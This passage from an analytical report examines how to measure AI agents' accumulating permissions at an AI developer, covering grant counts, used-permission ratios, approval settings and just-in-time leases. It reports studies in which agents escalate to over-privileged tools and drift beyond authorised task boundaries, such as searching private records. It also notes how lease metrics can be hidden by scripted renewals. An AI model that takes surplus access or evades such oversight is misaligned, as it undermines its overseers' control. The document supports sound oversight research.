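Recording a new set of grants each time an instance starts would be equally misleading. With about 26 permissions per instance, quarter 1 would have some 520,000 additions and nearly as many removals. The revocation ratio would be close to 1, and the real growth of 60 grants would be hard to see. The number of instances does matter for measuring how many copies of an agent could misuse a permission at once.

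Grants per task can show whether the same work takes more access than it used to, but only while tasks stay comparable. If staff start giving agents week-long projects instead of one-hour fixes, or an agent starts splitting each job among ten sub-agents, the denominator changes for reasons unrelated to access.

Computing power is easier to measure, but dividing by it has a similar weakness, because the amount of work an agent can do with the same computing power changes as models improve. Computing power can also grow much faster than access. In OpenAI's research organisation, for example, agents' working time per human workday more than tripled over the summer of 2026. If the number of human workers had stayed constant, grants per agent-day would have fallen by more than half over that period even if total grants had risen by 40%.

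*An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018), a study of the security rules in the Android operating system, measures a rule's age by the number of later changes to the policy instead of in days. As the study notes, rules age faster by this measure when developers make changes more often. A rate calculated per policy change could therefore stay flat while the number of changes per month rose.

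Dividing by the number of people responsible has a clearer purpose, which is to show roughly whether the need for oversight is growing faster than the staff. Chan and colleagues distinguish how much oversight a company needs from how much it achieves. If the same ten employees own all the roles in both quarters, each is responsible for 106 grants at the end of quarter 1 and 127 at the end of quarter 2. Whichever denominators the developer chooses, it should also report the total, because an intruder can try to exploit all 1,270 grants.

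### Broad grants, wider scopes and new versions

Each grant in the two-quarter example covers one permission. Real grants vary widely in breadth, and one broad grant can add as much access as many narrow ones while counting as only one addition.

Suppose a team has 50 grants, each for writing to one of the training group's 50 repositories, and replaces them with a single grant to write to every repository in the group. The agents can still write to the same repositories, but the register loses 50 grants and gains one. For that change alone, the revocation ratio is 50, and the weight of the team's grants falls from 150 to 3.

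The developer can correct for this by expanding each grant into operation-resource pairs before counting. The replacement then counts as no additions and no removals. If the group later grows from 50 repositories to 62, the growth counts as 12 new write permissions with a total weight of 36, even though nobody made a grant.

Counting permissions can make ordinary growth in the company's files look like a more generous access policy, because a role with access to everything gains a permission every time an engineer creates a repository. To correct for this, the developer can count permissions from new grants and permissions from new resources separately. It should also keep counting grants, because the number of grants shows how many decisions its staff are making.

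Duplicate grants inflate a count without adding access. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (Taylor and Martinovic, 2016) cites an analysis of 34,000 free Android apps in which more than 4% listed duplicate permissions. An agent role can similarly get the same permission twice, once directly and once through a group. This counts as two grants, and staff must remove both to end the access.

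Treating a new version of a role as a separate role inflates the counts of both additions and removals. Suppose version 1 of a role has 25 permissions, and version 2 keeps 24 of them and adds three. If the developer registers version 2 as a new role and retires version 1, it records 27 additions and 25 removals, or 0.93 removals per addition. Comparing the two sets of permissions gives three additions and one removal, or 0.33 removals per addition. The developer should therefore link each version to its predecessor and count only the differences. If version 1 stays active, both versions' permissions remain in the total, and nothing counts as removed.

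### Relaxed approval

An agent's authority can expand without any change in its permissions. In the hypothetical developer's table of important actions, 12 roles may change production code after one person has reviewed the change. If the developer drops the review requirement, all 12 can change production code on their own, but this contributes zero to grant velocity because no grants were added or removed.

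*Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) classifies a change to an access policy as relaxing it if the change adds a permission or removes a prohibition, and as restricting it if the change removes a permission or adds a prohibition. A review requirement is in effect a prohibition on unreviewed changes, so dropping it relaxes the policy. Likewise, lifting the developer's ban on agents deleting logs would count as an expansion even before any role received the permission.

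The permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose would capture such changes, since they include approval levels. A developer that keeps dated copies can compare them and count one expansion for each combination of role and action whose approval requirement has weakened. In the example, dropping the review counts as 12 expansions. These expansions belong in a separate tally from grants, since any formula for converting a missing reviewer into a number of grants would be arbitrary. The tally should also include requirements that have become stricter.

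Coding agents often have a setting that turns off approval requests. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who receive many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can turn off all of these requests with a single option, which Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations. The option doesn't change the user's credentials, so a list of grants would look the same before and after.

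### Anthropic's study of approval and interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides data on how often users relax approval. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the interface customers use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but saw only separate tool calls from customers' agents. To protect privacy, its researchers had Claude classify the conversations and did not read them themselves.

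Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

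Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, instead reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the figures, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

People's reasons for interrupting suggest that interruption figures are weak evidence of control over access. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. These interruptions are mostly meant to get the work done properly, so a user can interrupt often to correct the code without ever considering whether the agent should have had access to it.

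However, the rise in auto-approval may overstate how much control people have given up. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate, which may indicate that people were already approving many requests without much thought. If so, the auto-approval setting mainly removed a step that gave them little control.

Some new grants may come from the agent's own requests. In the study, 12% of the times Claude stopped on its own, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access. A person can respond to each request by widening the agent's access on the spot. A developer that logged these requests could see demand for access rising before the grants appeared in its register.

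Claude Code requires manual approval by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the increase in auto-approval may come from users gradually adjusting their settings to suit their preferences rather than from growing trust. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start, and the figures therefore do not establish that a typical user would change in the same way.

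These sessions are poor evidence about access inside an AI developer. Most involve customers working on their own software, and the study counts sessions and interruptions, not permissions. A customer who turns off approval for an afternoon puts their own files and accounts at risk, while a developer that turns it off for an agent role may expose a shared training cluster or a detector, and the change applies to every instance of the role. The study's approval figures also come from interactive sessions, in which a person is usually present, but a developer may leave agents running unattended on its internal platform.

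Anthropic reported that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help. These figures cover coding sessions and leave out permissions on the company's clusters or monitoring systems. They also may not apply to other companies, since Anthropic says its engineers have early access to new tools and work in a privileged position.

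### Studies of access over time

Few studies seem to have directly measured how fast permissions accumulate in organisations. Two have followed access over long periods, though mainly to answer other questions.

Smetters and Good (2009), in *How users use access control*, used data mining to examine more than ten years of access settings in a company's document-sharing systems and learn how much control people need over their shared files. They found that users rarely needed to change their access policies, but that the policies were quite complex. Users also belonged to more access and email groups than people had reported in earlier surveys. Staff can therefore have extensive access even when policies rarely change, and counting their grants is more reliable than asking them what they can reach.

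Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied accounts used by software, which makes his data more relevant to agents. Over roughly a year, he took about 100 snapshots of one large organisation's accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. About 11,000 accounts had at least one permission in the first snapshot, and about 20,000 more appeared later, either new or coming back into use.

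Parisel grouped the accounts by permission profile, the set of roles an account has and the level of the organisation at which each role applies. Of the roughly 12,000 later accounts that had existed long enough to assess, 99.2% ended up with a profile also found among the original accounts, nearly all of them by their first snapshot. The number of accounts thus grew much faster than the variety of their permissions, which supports counting agent roles instead of instances.

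Access may have changed despite this result. A profile records that an account can read at the level of a subscription, which is one of Azure's administrative units, but not which subscriptions or how many. An account that could read one subscription in January and ten in June would keep the same profile, so this method would miss one of the main ways agents' scope widens.

A log of changes to profiles can also miss growth in access. Parisel points out that an organisation can move accounts from one existing profile to another, perhaps far more powerful, without changing any profile. To detect such a move, a developer has to compare what each agent role could do at two dates.

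Parisel describes "ratchets" as irreversible escalation, but his definition doesn't require an account's privileges to rise. An account in a ratchet moves around a loop of profiles, and at least one step in the loop has no direct reverse. In the most active group of about 1,200 accounts, he found 132 with a persistent ratchet pattern. In a smaller group, five accounts shared a pattern that, when decoded by his own method, is a loop of three steps between profiles with equal risk scores. An account that only ever gained permissions would not form a loop, so it would not count as a ratchet.

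His data are more useful for showing how unevenly changes occur. One group of profiles absorbed 15 others at a single snapshot and 10 at another, which Parisel attributes to deliberate standardisation. Android's security policy has changed in similar jumps. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* found that major events tended to affect many rules at once.

A quarter's grant velocity may therefore largely reflect one decision. If 80 of the hypothetical developer's 420 additions in quarter 2 came from connecting a single new cluster, the other 340 would be only 13% more than quarter 1's total, whereas all 420 are 40% more. The 80 grants still add access, but the developer shouldn't expect another 80 next quarter unless it plans to connect another cluster.

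## Comparing the permissions agents hold with those they use

Grant velocity measures how fast a developer adds permissions, but not whether its agents need them. Agents may make daily use of all 80 grants that came with a new cluster, or they may never use most of them. Security teams usually look for surplus access by comparing the permissions an account holds with those it uses.

The used-permission ratio is the share of an agent's permissions that it exercised in a stated period:

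- Used-permission ratio = permissions exercised at least once in the period ÷ permissions held throughout the period

To compare the permissions an agent role holds with those it uses, an analyst expands the role's grants into operation-resource pairs and keeps those the role held throughout the period. The analyst then matches these pairs to the access logs, pooling the actions of all the role's instances, and counts the distinct permissions with at least one match. Permissions granted partway through the period belong in a separate count, because agents have had less time to use them.

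Suppose the hypothetical developer does this for the 1,000 permissions in its original register, using 90 days of logs.

| Type of permission | Held | Used in 90 days | Used-permission ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 700 | 350 | 50% |
| Write | 250 | 65 | 26% |
| Administrative | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 | 42% |

Agents used only a tenth of their administrative permissions, but they held so few that removing all 45 unused ones would raise the share of all permissions used only from 42% to 44%. The developer should therefore report this share separately for each type of permission and for write access to monitoring systems.

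### The observation window and gaps in the logs

Necessary permissions can look surplus when use is measured over a short window. A permission that an agent uses once a year, for an annual audit, goes unused in about three-quarters of 90-day windows. Emergency permissions can look surplus even over a full year. If staff need an agent to shut down a faulty cluster once every two years on average, at unpredictable times, the permission will go unused in about 88% of 90-day windows and 61% of one-year windows.

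A long window can count a permission as used long after the agent has stopped needing it. If the log watcher last edited a configuration in March, a one-year window would count that permission as used until the following March, even if the project ended long before then. A developer can avoid committing to one window by storing the date each agent last used each permission. It can also ask owners to mark the permissions they are keeping for rare events and explain why.

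The ratio also depends on what the logs record. Reads greatly outnumber changes on many systems, so administrators may not log reads, to save storage. If the hypothetical developer's logs omitted reads, its 350 used read permissions would look unused and the overall ratio would fall from 42% to 7%. Removing every permission that looked unused would stop most of the agents from working. It is safer to calculate the ratio only for the 300 write and administrative permissions, which gives 23%, and to list the other 700 as unobserved. The developer should also start logging the reads that matter most, such as reads of model weights.

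Commercial tools also depend on logs. According to Devicebase, a third-party site, customers must turn on extra log collection before Microsoft's Defender for Cloud can evaluate permissions on Google's cloud or those of some accounts on Amazon's. The tool also doesn't class accounts less than 90 days old as inactive.

### Microsoft's Permission Creep Index

Microsoft turned the comparison between permissions held and used into a single score. Its Permission Creep Index, part of Entra Permissions Management, rated accounts on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds from 0 to 100. *View key statistics and data about your authorization system*, a page of the product's documentation, lists two inputs. One was the high-risk permissions that an account held but didn't use, including permissions to modify or delete information. The other was "resource reach", the number of resources the account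 could access. Scores up to 33 were low, scores from 34 to 67 were medium, and anything above that was high. A graph showed the trend over 90 days.

The documentation doesn't disclose how much each unused permission counts, how much reach adds or what formula the product uses to combine them. A customer who saw a score rise from 40 to 60 could not tell from the score whether an engineer had granted new permissions, the account had stopped using old ones, or the company had created more resources. The descriptions of the bands make the score's meaning less clear, because an account can fall in the medium band for high-risk permissions that it does use. In January 2023 Microsoft told a customer that the index was a quantitative measure of risk, but Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* calls it "qualitative".

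Microsoft stopped selling the product on 1 April 2025. Dadzie (2025), in *11 days remaining*, told customers that support would end on 1 November of that year, although some could get an extension. Microsoft had promised to keep the index in Defender for Cloud, but Devicebase reports that the company is withdrawing it there too. A customer who had recorded only the index would lose the trend and could not continue it with another tool without the formula. A developer that stores the counts of permissions held and used can recalculate its measures without the product.

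### A threshold for rarely used permissions

A permission used once in 90 days and one used every hour both count as used in the basic ratio. Moolrajani, in *Identifying & Reducing Permission Explosion in AWS*, a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference, presented a formula that also reflects how often people use a permission and how many of them do. It applies to a role that several users share:

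- Utilisation of a permission = (median number of days its users used it ÷ days in the window) × (users who used it ÷ users who have the role)
- Under-use of a role = 1 − the average utilisation of its permissions

The under-use of a single permission is 1 minus its utilisation. Moolrajani's software recalculates each role every week from 90 days of data, with an under-use threshold of 0.90, although one slide gives 0.95. Suppose 20 people share a role, and 10 of them use a permission on 9 of the 90 days. Its utilisation is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and its under-use is 0.95, so the permission is removed at the 0.90 threshold.

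For one quality-assurance role, Moolrajani cut the permissions from 763 to 476 by removing the unused ones, and then to 286 by removing those that people rarely used. The basic ratio would have counted the 190 removed in the second step as used. Moolrajani removed them on the grounds that people often get a permission for a one-off task and then keep it. But the same rule would remove a permission that a quarterly job needs, and Moolrajani doesn't report in the slides whether any work failed afterwards.

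For agents, the formula's result depends on what counts as a user. If each instance counts as a user, an instance that runs for twenty minutes can normally use a permission on only one day in 90. No permission could then score much above 0.01, so the software would remove all of them. If the whole role counts as one user, the software keeps a permission only if agents use it on at least nine days in 90.

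### Evidence that most access goes unused

The best-known figures come from companies that sell tools for reducing access. In a 2023 report based on more than 500 risk assessments, Microsoft found that accounts used 1% of the permissions they held. More than 60% of accounts had used none of their permissions in 90 days, and more than 80% of the accounts belonging to software were inactive.

The report doesn't explain how Microsoft chose the organisations or averaged the results, and the 1% partly reflects how cloud permissions work. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 possible permissions across the three clouds and found that over half of all accounts were "super admins", with every permission on every resource. An administrator who held all 40,000 and used 400 of them, which would cover a very wide range of work, would still have used only 1%. The ratio also falls whenever a cloud provider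 launches a new service, because these administrators automatically gain permissions for it.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers business applications instead of cloud infrastructure. Oso sells authorisation software and produced the report with Cyera, a data security company. They analysed 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, and found that workers used 4% of their permissions in 90 days. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) calls this the first empirical study of how people use enterprise permissions in production, although Microsoft had published usage figures three years earlier. Oso acknowledges that the sample consists of companies that already invest in tools to manage access and data risk.

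Much of the gap between permissions held and permissions used comes from people who hardly use an application. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything in 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall usage rate of less than 1%, not 4%, so either the active workers hold far more permissions than the others or the figures cover different sets of applications. Separating inactive users from active users' unused permissions is still useful for agents, because a developer can retire a role that nobody has started for months but has to trim an active role permission by permission.

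The share of permissions used also depends on what counts as one permission. Oso defines a permission as an action on a type of resource, so a salesperson who can read 500 customer records and reads one has used 100% of that permission. If access to each record counted as a separate permission, the figure would be 0.2%.

The 99.8% figure for GitHub workflows comes from an academic study that compared permissions with the researchers' own judgement of what workflows need, not with logged use. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. It counted a workflow as over-privileged if it could write to the repository's code when the researchers expected it to need only read access. By their account, that judgement covers most of the workflows' purposes but not all of them. GitHub gave all workflows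 write access by default at the time, so the result largely shows that few developers had changed the default.

These figures describe people and conventional software, with no separate result for AI agents. They make it plausible that an agent running with a person's credentials will hold far more access than it needs, but they can't show how much of that access the agent will use.

### Why use does not prove need

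When people don't use a permission for months, they probably don't need it. Inferring that an account needs every permission it uses is less reliable for agents, which may use a permission simply because it is available. Oso predicts that agents given human permissions will use all of them, but it labels its comparison illustrative. Experiments on how agents choose tools give better evidence.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 544 scenarios, and 6 of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six can complete the task, so the agent never needs a high-privilege tool. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this. The agent has five turns, and the lower-privilege tools return temporary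 faults, such as connection errors. A case counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

The rates include both agents' first choices and what they do after a fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in 5 of the 544 scenarios. In another 13, it chose one after trying a single lower-privilege tool, and in another 35, after trying two.

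In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models and separated these cases (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). Each lower-privilege tool failed on its first call and worked on its second.

| Model | High-privilege tool as first choice | Before trying every lower-privilege tool | At any point |
|---|---|---|---|
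| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.9% | 63.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The agents seldom began with a high-privilege tool, but most of them often ended up using one. The middle column, which uses Yang and colleagues' definition, leaves out cases in which an agent tried each of the three lower-privilege tools once and then escalated, even though retrying any of them would have worked. Including these cases raises Kimi K2.5's rate from 18% to 87%.

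In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With the standard prompt, it tried one lower-privilege tool, got an error and switched to a high-privilege tool, so its used-permission ratio was 33% (two of its six tools). When the tool descriptions included privilege ratings, it tried all three lower-privilege tools before switching to the same high-privilege tool, which raised the ratio to 67%. When the prompt also told it to prefer low privilege and retry, it called the first tool again and succeeded, so the most careful behaviour produced the lowest ratio, 17%. Counting only successful calls doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio is then 17% in all three cases, even though the agent used a high-privilege tool in two of them.

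Together, the ratings and the instruction cut the share of all scenarios in which this model used a high-privilege tool from 77% to 39%. None of the tasks required such a tool under either prompt. A developer could therefore see its agents' use of powerful permissions fall by about half after a change in wording, or rise during a week of server faults, even though the work needed the same access.

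These rates are rough guides to what an AI developer would see, because the tools were simulated, the lower-privilege ones failed by design, and newer models are now available. Results can also vary greatly between set-ups. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, against 12.9% in the rerun, where after its first error the model often called tools that didn't exist.

The results still weaken the case for basing future access on past use. In their proposal for agent planning, Parkinson and colleagues suggest that when an agent borrows the same permission in enough of its recent tasks, its owner should consider making the permission permanent. They treat repeated use as evidence that the agent needs the permission, but not that permanent access is safe. If the agent uses the permission out of habit, repeated use isn't good evidence of need either, and the owner could grant permanent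 access that the agent may not need.

For agents, a low used-permission ratio is therefore still evidence of surplus access, if it is measured over a suitable window with complete logs. A high ratio is less informative, because the role could fit the agent's work well or the agent could be using whatever permissions it has.

### Acting beyond what was authorised

An agent can also go beyond what its task authorises. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines an authorisation boundary by the data an agent may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may continue. An agent drifts when at least one of its actions crosses this boundary in pursuit of the user's goal, without an attacker's instructions. In the paper's example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact's details, but the agent also searches private customer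 records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks in seven areas of work, including finance, security and cloud computing. Each task has a permitted way to complete it and a tempting shortcut that isn't permitted. The results of permitted steps contain details that make the shortcut seem like a natural next step, but they don't include an instruction to take it. The researchers listed the forbidden calls for each task in advance, and a program checked whether the agent made any of them.

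Of the 13 models tested, the six that completed at least 90% of the tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 92% of the tasks and drifted in 57% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest drift rate, 3%, but it completed only 27% of the tasks and so had less opportunity to drift. The most common form of drift was collecting more data than the task allowed, usually in the early or middle part of a run.

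Drift also recurred when the researchers repeated a task. Over four runs, the standard deviation of each model's drift rate was less than two percentage points. For the three models that drifted most, a task that produced drift at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average, which is too consistent to be explained by an occasional unlucky choice.

Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often drift happens in ordinary use. They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs produced drift, which raises the drift rates. One of the two models they used for those trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest drift rate of the 13, at 61%. On the other hand, the program could miss forbidden actions that nobody had listed, which would lower the rates.

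A model's ranking can depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of the eight models in the tool-choice experiment but the second-highest of the 13 here. One possible reason is that the high-privilege tools in that experiment had descriptions that openly mentioned bypassing controls or using master credentials, while much of the drift here was reading a little more than the task called for.

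Authorisation drift measures conduct beyond a fixed boundary, so despite its name it does not measure privilege creep, which is growth in what agents have permission to do. The two can move in opposite directions. If the log watcher keeps opening evaluation results that its task doesn't cover, that counts as drift. If the developer responds by adding those results to its permitted data, the same conduct no longer counts as drift in the next measurement, but the role has gained a permission. A developer that reported only drift would record this as an improvement.

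Surplus permissions make drift easier. An agent can't search a manager's mailbox if the mail system refuses the request, however useful the search seems.

### Permissions held and permissions required

The better comparison is between the permissions an agent holds and those its assigned task requires. Suppose reviewers at the hypothetical developer work out which of the 1,000 permissions the roles' current tasks require.

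| | Required | Not required | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in 90 days | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| Unused in 90 days | 40 | 540 | 580 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The agents hold 660 permissions that they do not need. A clean-up based on the logs alone would remove all 580 unused permissions, including 40 that the agents need, and would keep 120 that they use but do not need.

Parkinson and colleagues note that estimates of the permissions a task needs can be too narrow or too broad. An estimate that is too narrow interrupts the work, and staff may then grant wide access to resume it. An estimate that is too broad hides surplus permissions by counting them as necessary.

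Even researchers who design the tasks can get this wrong. A human reviewer audited 20 of Cao and colleagues' tasks and judged that only 70% had a feasible permitted route. People also disagree about how much power a tool carries. In the rerun of the tool-choice test, an independent rater sorted 150 tools into read, write and administrative classes, and agreed with Parkinson and colleagues' labels on 82% of them. Most disagreements were about whether a tool belonged in the write or administrative class.

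A developer can test an estimate by removing permissions one at a time, starting with the most powerful, and running the task on dummy resources after each removal. The developer restores a permission only if the task fails without it. For a role with 25 permissions this takes 25 rounds, and at the end no remaining permission can be removed without the task failing. The most powerful permissions should go first because some permissions can substitute for others. If either of two tools can publish an article, the developer will keep whichever one they try to remove last. Restoring every permission before removing the next would wrongly suggest that the task needs neither tool, since it would succeed without either one alone.

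Each round needs several runs because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to access. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 20% of the scenarios in the rerun with the standard prompt, mostly because it stopped and reported temporary errors instead of retrying. A tester who saw one such failure might wrongly conclude that the agent needed more permissions.

Testing works best for tasks that repeat, such as summarising logs. Nobody can list every permission that an assignment like "make training faster" will need before the work starts. For roles with open-ended work, the developer can ask two reviewers to estimate separately which permissions the role needs, and report both estimates. If one reviewer puts the surplus at 600 permissions and the other at 700, a rise of 50 in the next quarter is weak evidence of a real change unless both of them find it.

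## Measuring how long access lasts: standing, temporary and expired grants

An agent may need a permission for only a small part of the time it holds it. Suppose the hypothetical developer's log watcher does need to edit run configurations, but only to repair failed runs. In a 30-day month, it makes three two-hour repairs. The role holds the permission for 720 hours and uses it for six. Reviewers would class the permission as required, and the used-permission ratio would count it as used. For the other 714 hours, though, its only effect is to let a mistaken or manipulated agent change a run.

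Security teams call this standing access, because it stays active whether or not a task needs it. Five measures show how much standing access agents have and whether their temporary access really ends:

- Standing share = active grants with no end date ÷ all active grants
- Authority-time = permissions held × hours held, optionally weighted by power
- Median grant life = the time by which half of a set of grants have stopped working
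- Overdue share = grants past their end date that still work ÷ all active grants with an end date
- Revocation delay = time from the moment access should end to the last request that the system accepts

Over the month, the log watcher accumulated 720 permission-hours of authority-time, or 2,160 if a write permission has a weight of 3. The repairs needed less than 1% of that. Parkinson and colleagues use "authority-time" more narrowly, for access above an agent's baseline, added up over a task. A log records each edit as a single moment, so measuring hours of use requires a rule for how much time to count. The example counts the full length of every task in which the agent used the permission.

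Calculating median grant life only from grants that have ended can understate it. Suppose a developer makes ten grants on the same day. A year later, four have ended, each after a week, and six are still active. The median for the ended grants is one week, but the median for all ten is more than a year. Active grants therefore have to stay in the calculation, even though nobody knows yet how long they will last.

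The standing share also needs a cut-off, because a grant that ends in 2040 is permanent in practice. A developer can count any grant longer than, say, a year as standing, so that nobody can lower the share by giving grants distant end dates.

### How just-in-time access works

The alternative is just-in-time access, which ends with the task. For the log watcher, it would work as follows:

1. A run fails, and an instance of the log watcher asks for permission to edit that run's configuration for two hours.
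2. A system outside the agent checks the request against a policy, or passes it to a person if the stakes are high.
3. If the request succeeds, the system issues a credential that works only for that configuration and expires after two hours.
4. The access ends when the credential expires, or sooner if the agent finishes early. Nobody has to remember to remove it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes what the check in step 2 should cover: whether a valid chain of delegation leads to the request, whether the operation and its details fit the policy, whether the timing is acceptable and whether the origin of the request is clear enough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would limit access strictly to the length of the immediate task, with approval by a person or a third party where appropriate.

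An agent has to prove its identity to get a credential, but proving its identity seems to require a credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* resolves this with a starting identity that lets the agent request access but not act. A developer should test that this identity can only request access, because any other permission attached to it is standing access.

Companies have long used similar tools for human administrators. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes these tools as checking a person's identity or an approval ticket, then opening a time-limited session in which the person can do anything the account allows. The paper proposes tying an agent's credential to a signed description of the action instead, so that approval to fix one configuration would not also cover the others.

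The policy check is only as good as the system's information about the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that there is no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing approved purposes in a form that computer systems can enforce. Without one, the system may check only whether the log watcher is ever allowed to edit configurations. Because it is, the system would then approve every such request.

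### Leases that agents keep renewing

A lease is a grant that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it. If the log watcher renews a two-hour lease 11 times a day, and each renewal starts a new two-hour period, the permission is active for 22 hours in every 24.

| Measure, over 30 days | Standing grant | Two-hour lease renewed 11 times a day | Two-hour lease for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
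| Leases issued | 0 | 330 | 3 |
| Hours held | 720 | 660 | 6 |
| Hours used | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Share of held hours used | 0.8% | 0.9% | 100% |

Replacing the standing grant with the renewed lease cuts authority-time by only 8%, but most of the other measures would look excellent. Every grant has an end date, the median grant life is two hours, no grant is overdue, and the revocation ratio is 1 because all 330 leases end on time.

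The developer can detect the problem from the hours held if it calculates them for the role rather than for each lease. Twelve instances could start one after another, each with its own two-hour lease, and keep the role's access open all day without any renewals. An analyst should therefore merge a role's leases that overlap or closely follow one another before measuring how long access lasted.

The number of renewals per task helps explain a high total. A few renewals may mean only that repairs take longer than two hours, in which case the developer should lengthen the lease. Hundreds of renewals with almost no edits suggest that someone has written a script to renew the permission automatically.

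The developer should also record what share of requests the policy approved without a person. A well-designed policy could have approved all three useful leases in the table, so automatic approval is a problem only if the policy never refuses. A tester can check this by requesting permission to edit configurations for a task that plainly doesn't need it, such as summarising a log. If the system approves the request, it is checking the role without checking whether the task needs the permission.

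### A test of permissions based on the task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that uses a task's written description to decide which permissions an agent should get. The agent receives a permission only if the permission passes three checks. First, a role ceiling limits each department to the permissions its work could ever require. Second, a classifier, which is a small language model that Noyan trained, predicts which permissions the task needs. Third, three rules forbid risky combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, except in departments whose work requires them.

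The September 2026 evaluation used 600 task descriptions that a language model had written for an imaginary company with six departments. Each description had a label listing the minimum permissions the task needed, out of 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission had a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk, and the 15 weights totaled 31.

The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of this weight on average, and adding the classifier raised the figure to 84.4%. These percentages compare the system with an agent that holds all 15 permissions for every task, which makes any restriction look impressive. The role ceiling is a more realistic baseline, and the classifier removed 78% of the weight that remained under it. Of the 4.85 points left per task, only about 0.5 were surplus.

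The drawback of this precision was that the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the role ceiling raised that to 23%. In practice, these tasks would fail, or the agent would ask someone for more access. With only 100 tasks, the classifier's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the system to block access in a real company. The system had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and its precision, the share of granted permissions that the task needed, had to average at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions. The strictest reached a precision of 0.94 but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which Noyan gave six examples instead of training, withheld a necessary permission in 11%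 of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

The rules about combinations made no difference while the classifier was working. Without it, they reduced the access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair, but the rules removed one because the department held both all the time. Noyan suggests checking combinations as the agent uses its permissions, which would avoid most of these failures, but did not test this.

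Noyan works independently, and the results come from a single synthetic dataset. All the tasks were legitimate and no agent carried any of them out, so the evaluation doesn't show how the system would perform under attack. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who altered a task description could get the classifier to grant too much access. The evaluation measures how many permissions an agent gets, but not how long it keeps them. If permissions last as long as the task, an agent looking after a three-week training run keeps them for about 500 hours.

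### Leases that draw on a budget

Under Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, an agent holds a small baseline of permissions and leases anything more. A lease can last at most 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight, so an agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. Leased permissions, unlike baseline ones, also use up a budget for as long as the agent holds them, which gives the agent a reason to return them early.

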